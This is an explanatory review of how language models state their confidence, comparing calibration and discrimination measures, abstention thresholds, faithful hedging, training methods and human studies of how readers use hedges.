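# Stated confidence in language models, and how it compares with abstaining and searching

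## What it means for a model to state its confidence, and how that is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually sound as fluent and assured as their right ones, so the two are hard to tell apart from the wording. One remedy is to have the model include in its output an estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Researchers call this estimate stated confidence or verbalised confidence.

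In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three wrong answers. DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A real organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A model could give that name alone, give it and add "about 60% sure", reply "I don't know", or search the web and answer from what it finds.

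A bare answer doesn't warn the reader that it may be wrong. Adding "about 60% sure" does, but the label is useful only if about 60% of the answers that carry it are right, and the reader still has to decide what to do with a 60% answer. Replying "I don't know" misleads nobody, but it discards a guess that might well have been right. Searching takes time and money, and it can turn up a bad page. Whoever runs the model can also ask it the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree, although this check doesn't appear in the reply.

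### Numbers, hedges and explanations

Stated confidence is easiest to work with when it is a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called this form "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to answer arithmetic questions and then state its confidence, either as a percentage such as 61% or as one of five words such as "medium". Each word covered a range of 20 percentage points, and the researchers scored it as the midpoint, so "medium" counted as 0.5.

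Ordinary prose expresses confidence in phrases such as "probably", "I believe" and "without a doubt" rather than in numbers. These phrases need numerical values before anyone can check them against the facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to assign them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a list of phrases running from complete ignorance to certainty, and three smaller language models scored sentences containing them from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, ignoring whether the content was true. The method then fits a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1, to those scores, because "probably" does not mean exactly 70% to everyone. The raters are language models, so human readers may interpret the same phrases differently.

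The third form is an explanation of why the model is unsure. For example, the model might write that it has seen these initials used for a British film body but cannot identify the first word. SaySelf, a method that Tianyang Xu and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to write such an explanation together with a number. Unlike a number alone, an explanation can show a reader which part of the answer to check. But it has no scale, so most of the measures below apply only to the number that accompanies it.

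Different ways of eliciting a model's confidence do not always measure the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. Before running the study, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the threshold for treating the formats as one measurement. The number and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07. Part of the reason is that the numbers varied little, with 13,121 of 15,000 responses at 90 or higher. Larger and newer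 models may well do better, but a confidence result obtained with one prompt may still not hold for another.

### Token confidence, sampling agreement and P(True)

Some other measures of confidence do not depend on what the model writes about itself. One is token confidence, the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. The model computes a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate this with almost no extra computation.

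Lin, Hilton and Evans objected that token confidence concerns the wording of an answer and not the claim it makes. Someone who says a vaccine will probably work is talking about the vaccine, not the words. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to each of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Its token confidence in whichever one it prints is 0.3, although the three give the same answer and their probabilities add up to 0.9.

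Sampling agreement is measured by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and counting how many answers agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Even someone who didn't know the correct date would have good reason to distrust all three answers, because no two agree.

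Counting matching answers is trivial when the answers are dates. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer. The usual test is whether each answer implies the other. Semantic entropy is a common summary of the result. It is zero when every answer falls into one group and grows as the answers spread over more groups.

Sampling directly measures the spread of a model's answers, which is not quite the same as confidence. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) use "uncertainty" for the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to check against, and "confidence" for the belief that an answer is correct, which the facts can confirm or refute. In one of their examples, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agree but are all wrong. Agreement becomes a measure of confidence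 only when someone interprets "eight out of ten" as an 80% chance of being right, and experiments are needed to test that interpretation.

Calibration also differs from faithful uncertainty, which means that the doubt a model expresses in words matches its internal uncertainty, as shown, for instance, by repeated sampling. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times, each time with stated certainty, is faithful in this sense but badly miscalibrated.

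Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first proposes an answer. In a second prompt, the experimenter shows it the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the word "True". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". As with stated confidence, the model judges its own answer, but the figure never appears in the text. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, before proposing one.

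In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sort methods by the access and computation they need, and the signals differ a good deal in both.

| Signal | Where the figure comes from | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's output text | Text only | Little beyond the answer |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None beyond the answer |
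| Sampling agreement | Share of repeated answers with the same meaning | Text only | One full answer per sample |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" after a second prompt | Token probabilities | One short extra run |

Many commercial models return only text, so their confidence can be estimated only by asking the model to state it or by sampling several answers and checking how much they agree. Asking is appealing largely because sampling multiplies the cost.

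### Calibration and discrimination

Any confidence signal can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers.

A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. Lin, Lan and colleagues make the same point about any constant forecast. A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one.

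The model that states absurd numbers is easier to fix than the one that always states 60%. Recalibration uses questions with known answers to adjust a model's confidence scores so that they match its observed accuracy. It can show, for example, that an answer is wrong when this model states "98%", and the score can be lowered to reflect that. Recalibration cannot fix the model that always states 60%, because that model gives its right and wrong answers the same score.

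Suppose, for example, that a model is given 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 50% chance on 30, and a 20% chance on the other 20. If it answers them all, it should get 45 + 15 + 4 = 64 right and 36 wrong. We can compare three versions of this model that differ only in the confidence they state. The exact model states the true chance for each question. The flat model states 64% every time. The overconfident model ranks the questions correctly but states confidence that is too high, giving 95%, 80% and 60% where the true chances are 90%, 50% and 20%.

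Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

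The overconfident model has gaps of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.195. The exact model and the flat model both have an ECE of zero, which is a reason not to rely on ECE alone.

The number of bins can affect how methods compare. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With 15 bins, the probe's ECE was 0.050, clearly worse than the 0.037 for stated confidence. With 10 bins and the same scores, the two were nearly equal, at 0.034 for the probe and 0.033 for stated confidence.

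AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The flat model scores exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The exact model scores 0.82, and so does the overconfident model, because inflating the figures did not change their order.

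### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Its main attraction is what it does to incentives. Say the true probability of being right is p and the model reports r. The expected cost is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

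The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is smallest when r equals p and grows as r moves away from p in either direction. When p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for a report of 0.6, 0.28 for a report of 0.8, and 0.40 for a report of 1.

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. The squared difference between report and outcome is proper, and so is the logarithmic score. The absolute difference is not proper, because it rewards overclaiming. If the true probability is 0.6, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.40. ECE is not proper either, because the flat model gets a perfect score of zero while misreporting its chances on all hundred questions. This matters most when the score is used as a reward in training,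 because training then pushes the model towards whatever report scores best.

The expected Brier score cannot be lower than p(1 − p). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use this minimum to calculate how much a model's score worsens when it states only a limited set of confidence values. If every value the model states is at least δ away from the true probability, its expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) + δ². For example, a model that never states less than 90% has an expected score of at least 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 on a question where its true chance of being correct is 0.6.

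In work on weather forecasting published in 1973, Murphy showed that the Brier score over a set of questions equals reliability, minus resolution, plus a term set by overall accuracy alone. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates the questions a model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. For the exact model, the score is 0 − 0.078 + 0.230 = 0.152. The flat model has zero resolution, so its score is 0.230.

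| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90%, 50%, 20% | 0 | 0.82 | 0.152 |
| Flat | 64% throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.230 |
| Overconfident | 95%, 80%, 60% | 0.195 | 0.82 | 0.212 |

By the Brier score, then, the overconfident model is slightly better than the perfectly calibrated flat one.

Real models can come close to the flat case. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, the models were right only 28% of the time. Stated confidence was much better calibrated than sampling agreement, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070. But it had lower resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low largely because it stayed near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never went above 0.50 after recalibration.

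Training can also lower ECE without improving AUROC, as happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier loss. A paper that reports only ECE can therefore make a model look better even though it is no better at identifying its own mistakes.

All of these figures also require judging each answer right or wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that studies use different tests of correctness, from exact matching to equivalence of meaning, and then compare results as if the tests were the same. Strict matching against a list of accepted answers can mark a correct answer wrong because it is missing from the list, which makes the model's confidence in it look like overconfidence.

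### When to answer and when to abstain

A probability is useful for deciding how to act, and the simplest decision is whether to give the answer or withhold it. A model that withholds its answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", is abstaining. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the basic rule for pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an input it cannot classify safely. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate a version in which an error carries a penalty and a rejection carries a smaller one. The best policy is then to reject whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

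For question answering it helps to fix the threshold first and let it determine the penalty. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. That beats the zero for abstaining when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiply out, cancel the pt on both sides, and what remains is p > t. So the rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 3, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. At t = 0 wrong answers cost nothing and guessing is always worth a try, which is how ordinary accuracy scoring works.

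Papers write this rule on different scales. Terven and colleagues score a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, so the expected score for answering is p − t. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also use a version that gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Stretching a scale or shifting it by a constant does not change which choice scores higher, so all of these versions lead to the same decisions, but their totals are not comparable. For example, a net 30 points on the first scale is 7.5 on Terven and colleagues' scale.

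If the model can choose how many of the hundred questions to answer, two more measures apply. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The two have to be read together, because a model can get its selective risk close to zero by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. If it answers nothing, selective risk is undefined.

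| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, t = 0 | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 | Score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 64 | 36 | 100% | 36% | 64 | 28 | −44 | −260 |
| The 80 at 0.9 and 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 60 | 40 | 0 | −120 |
| The 50 at 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

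At t = 0.75, answering everything scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, well below the score for abstaining on every question. Answering only the first 50 scores 45 − 3 × 5 = +30. This withholds 19 right answers, 15 from the middle group and 4 from the hardest, and avoids 31 wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends entirely on the penalty for a wrong answer, and a penalty of 3 suits some readers and not others. The table also leaves out searching, which might make some of the doubtful questions safe to answer but has drawbacks of its own.

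People who cannot quantify how bad an error is sometimes set a target instead, such as the highest coverage that keeps selective risk under 10% or the lowest risk that still covers 80% of questions. Franc and colleagues proved that both targets lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's costs, which is to rank the questions by expected risk and answer up to a cut-off (choosing at random, if necessary, for questions exactly at the cut-off). The ranking requires discrimination. Someone with labelled examples can find the cut-off by trial, even if the stated numbers are inaccurate. A reader or program that takes "80%" at face value and compares it with a 75% cut-off needs calibration as well.

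At t = 0.75, the exact model applies the rule to its stated confidence, answers the right 50 questions and scores 30 points. The flat model states 64% on every question, which is below the threshold, so it answers none and scores 0. The overconfident model states 80% on the middle group, answers 80 questions and also scores 0. Recalibration would raise the overconfident model's score to 30, because it already ranks the questions correctly by how likely it is to get them right. The flat model would first have to learn to distinguish the questions it is more likely to get right from the others.

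## The case for stating uncertainty and letting the reader decide

If a model abstains below a confidence threshold, whoever chooses the threshold chooses it for every reader. If the exact model abstains below 75% on its hundred questions, a reader who only wants leads, and will check each one anyway, loses 19 right answers. If it answers everything without stating its confidence, a reader with a threshold of 0.75 scores −44 points. If it answers everything and states its confidence as 90%, 50% or 20%, the first reader gets all 64 right answers, and the second can ignore answers below 75% and score 30 points.

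This only works if the model's statements carry information and the reader makes use of them. The evidence on both is mixed.

### The price of removing errors by abstaining

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make a detailed case for stating uncertainty. They consider short factual questions with one clear answer, put to models that cannot search. Many of these questions are obscure, such as which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. In their view, models have improved on such questions mostly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at telling which facts they have stored.

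In the collected studies, confidence signals usually separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

To show the effect of such an AUROC, the researchers simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Right answers tended to receive higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped a lot. After recalibration, the scores were almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then raised the threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. At that threshold, the model withheld 52% of its right answers, a loss they call the "utility tax". The tax is still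 about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

Per hundred questions, the model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. The 5% target is a share of all hundred questions, so about 12% of the answers the model still gives are wrong. Reducing that share, the selective risk, to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers, given the score distributions in this simulation. That number depends heavily on how the simulated scores behave near the top of the scale, and it may be lower with real scores.

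Real models face a similar trade-off on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. No model in the comparison gives many right answers and few wrong ones. Most of the leading models refuse few questions and make many errors, while those with fewer errors refuse many questions and give fewer right answers. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess misconduct. The models learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to factual mistakes. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often have no internal trace of a factual mistake that they could report.

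Yona and colleagues present this limit on discrimination as a conjecture. Other researchers think that models encode more about the truth of their answers than current probes can detect, in which case better probes would lower the tax. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single signal covers all obscure facts, since probes that work on one kind of question tend to do badly on others.

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers, and that figure is accurate. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers, while stating them all without a hedge produces 40 confident errors. The third option is to give all hundred answers and mark them as doubtful. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis. They compare this to medicine, where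 patients can trust a doctor who doesn't know everything, as long as the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hunch.

Forty of the hundred answers are still wrong under the new definition, and hedging an error reduces the damage only if the reader checks the answer or gives it less weight. Like abstaining, hedging also depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.71, a model will hedge many right answers and state some wrong ones firmly. But a misplaced hedge does less harm than a misplaced refusal, because the reader still gets the answer.

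### Faithful uncertainty and how to measure it

Yona and colleagues ask for faithful uncertainty in each answer, because hedging every answer equally would not help the reader choose which ones to check. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one. They think this is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because the wording only has to match the model's own tendencies, which requires no access to the truth. Wrong answers that the model repeats consistently will remain. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and leave them to efforts to give models more knowledge.

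The measure comes from an earlier paper. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a reply into separate claims and give each claim two scores. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by how the reply words it. Confidence is a form of sampling agreement: they ask the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the claim. A second language model, Gemini Ultra, does the scoring. The faithfulness of the reply is then

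faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model replies "I think Obama was born in 1961", which conveys about 60% confidence, and 18 of the 20 new answers (90%) are compatible with 1961. The gap is 0.3, so faithfulness is 0.7, and the model has hedged too much. If it says "Obama was born in 1961", which conveys full confidence, and only 12 of the 20 (60%) are compatible, the gap is 0.4 and the model has hedged too little.

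A plain average of these scores would give a misleadingly high score to a model that never hedges and happens to be consistent on most questions. The researchers therefore sort replies into ten bands by confidence and give every band equal weight. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random.

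A model can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model is asked for the birth years of a hundred minor actors, after training on a popular website that gets many of them wrong. For each actor, it repeats the website's year 19 times out of 20 and gives its confidence as 95% each time. Its faithfulness is 1 because its wording matches its internal state, but if only 40 of the years are right, its calibration error is 0.55.

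Another model attaches "about 60% sure" to its answers to all 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives the same answer every time, and all 50 answers are right. On the other 50, only 20% of its repeated answers match the one it gave, and 10 of the given answers are right. With 60 of 100 answers right, its calibration is perfect. But its faithfulness is only 0.6, because its stated confidence differs from the consistency of its answers by 0.4 on every question. If its stated confidence were faithful, the reader would know which half to trust. In the birth-year example, faithfulness does not protect the reader. How much it helps therefore depends on how often a model's consistent answers are true.

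In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions and found them far from faithful. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their faithfulness scores (cMFG) were between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain made them hedge more, but often in the wrong places. That prompt raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set, but adding worked examples to it lowered the score to 0.53.

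### Better hedges by prompting

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were not asked to express uncertainty, and reached only 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset.

MetaFaith itself is a recipe for writing better prompts. A language model such as GPT-4o writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The most effective version describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals. The researchers also tried prompts with the hedging examples but without the description. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things:

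| Model | Simple request to hedge | With hedging examples | With examples and self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging examples alone accounted for between half and three quarters of the gain. The rest came from telling the model that it senses its own uncertainty well. This is a little surprising, since that description gives the model no new information about the question.

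People comparing the replies preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple request 83% of the time. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the replies help people make better decisions. Measuring decisiveness is also imprecise. When Liu and colleagues checked the 2024 scoring method against human ratings of hedges, the correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own version.

Some methods that aim to align confidence with accuracy made the model's wording less faithful. One, which prompts the model to state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Temperature scaling, a standard form of recalibration, raised some scores and lowered others.

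### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if it uses them in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with 80% agreement among a particular model's sampled answers, its users could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's agreement over the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted agreement in new sentences with the same phrase.

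GPT-5's average error was fairly low within one dataset, at 0.11, but rose to 0.26 on other datasets. A user who learned how to interpret "probably" in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions could badly misjudge it on science questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its phrases all correspond to nearly the same level of agreement, so that level is easy to predict and the choice of phrase gives the user little information.

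Most models appeared to rank their phrases consistently from one dataset to the next. Much of that consistency came from the distinction between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. So a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but usually much less from the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

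A MetaFaith-style prompt didn't fix this. It pushed the phrases closer together in the four models Liu and Cohan tested. Such a prompt can make a model's hedges better match what people understand by them while reducing the number of distinct levels of confidence the model expresses.

### Training a model with its reader in mind

Two methods from 2024 include a reader in the training process. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) studied paragraph-length replies, which can contain many claims of varying reliability. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance that". They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. A simulated reader,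 also a language model, read each paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule turned those probabilities into the reward. Both simulated and human readers made better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of models trained for factual accuracy, at similar accuracy.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained language models on short trivia answers. A speaker model produced several answers to each question, and a listener model accepted or rejected each one according to how confident it sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. In a test, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained models, and accepted right ones about as often as before training. Besides hedging, the trained models said "I don't know" more often when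 they were likely to be wrong, and used details and an authoritative tone when they were likely to be right.

Most later methods left the reader out of training and trained for faithfulness instead. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) credits Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a fine-tuning method from Eikema and colleagues (2025), with better calibrated hedges. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe an inherent problem with this kind of fine-tuning. A training example that says "I'm not sure" is right only if the model is unsure, and training changes what the model knows. A fixed set of examples can therefore teach the model to doubt facts it has learned, or to assert facts it hasn't.

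*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) trains a model to state uncertainty that reflects how much its own answers vary. The model answers a question several times, stating its uncertainty each time, and the method measures how widely the answers spread. It treats 52 and 53 as different answers even when the sentences around them are nearly identical, a difference that general measures of similarity in meaning can miss. Training then favours the statements of uncertainty that best match the spread, without trying to change the answers.

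On TriviaQA, the method was right on 65% of the half of its answers with the least stated uncertainty, compared with 57% for the best earlier method tested. On a set of mathematics problems, it tied with the best earlier method at 74%. SaySelf, which appeared in the same year as the two reader-based methods, is also trained without a reader.

### How people read hedges

People have to interpret a hedge before they can use it, and they interpret it differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, with five ratings per sentence. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, discarding those from workers who hadn't followed the instructions and those more than one standard deviation from the average. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, so it is hard to say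 how many reflect real disagreement. The workers also didn't have to make any decisions based on the sentences, so this is evidence only about how people interpret hedges.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages for a lower and an upper limit on the probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer. In English the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest expressions lower values. The groups are small, but a hedge may well convey a different probability when translated from English.

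A more serious problem with unhedged answers is that people trust them too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured using token probabilities or P(True). With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

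In a second set of experiments, 179 participants saw explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence language. People adjusted their estimates to the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is probably the best evidence that readers can use stated doubt. However, the researchers chose the questions to cover the whole range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, which left more room for overconfidence to show than easier questions would have. The researchers also supplied the wording themselves, so the result shows how well-placed hedges could help readers, although the models of that time placed them badly.

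### Whether hedges change what people do

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Both hedges express much the same doubt, so grammatical person matters more to readers than the level of doubt alone would suggest.

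In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. When the researchers asked models to express confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. If readers take a plain answer as a sure one, most of the errors made by a model that hedges only occasionally will look reliable.

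Two experiments from 2026 help explain why the results differ. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 people read messages from a partner in a puzzle task and judged whether the partner had placed a piece correctly. Only 36% of the placements were correct. With generic messages, people rated correct and wrong placements the same, with a difference of −0.1 on a 100-point scale. The difference was 16.8 points with more detailed messages and 27.7 with hedged messages, about the same as when people could see the board (26.6). In an exploratory group of 42 people who saw "self-hedged" messages, it was only 8.8. The label suggests that the AI partner chose these hedges itself. If so, people can use good hedges very well, but the model is not good at writing them.

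In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each word that grew darker as the word's token confidence fell. Everyone could search the web. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not change agreement but made people less sure of their own answers. No display reliably improved accuracy.

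Showing uncertainty figures for each reasoning step also led people to check outside sources less. This counts against the view that hedging prompts readers to check for errors. Some participants seem to have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. However, the researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, so participants saw the kind of overconfident figures that models often produce.

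General warnings can lower trust overall, but they do even less to help people choose between answers because, like the flat model's 64%, they are the same for every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a health study of 500 people, those who saw messages about the risks of language models trusted the models less (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale) but felt no better able to decide when to rely on one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they mostly failed to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

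Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty or of the verdict made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system.

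### How defenders answer

Defenders of stated uncertainty can reasonably argue that readers ignore hedges because the hedges are unreliable. Someone who has watched a model hedge right answers and assert wrong ones has good reason to disregard its tone. Steyvers and colleagues and the puzzle study both support this, since people did much better when the wording was informative. But the benefit depends on models stating their confidence faithfully, which prompting has only partly achieved.

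Another objection is that people like confident answers and will avoid a product that keeps hedging. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against uncertain wording in the human preference data that developers use to train models, so training may discourage hedging. Yona and colleagues answer that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work. In a long reply, the model can flag a single date or line of code without slowing the reader down. They also accept that users will have to learn to expect and interpret expressions of uncertainty.

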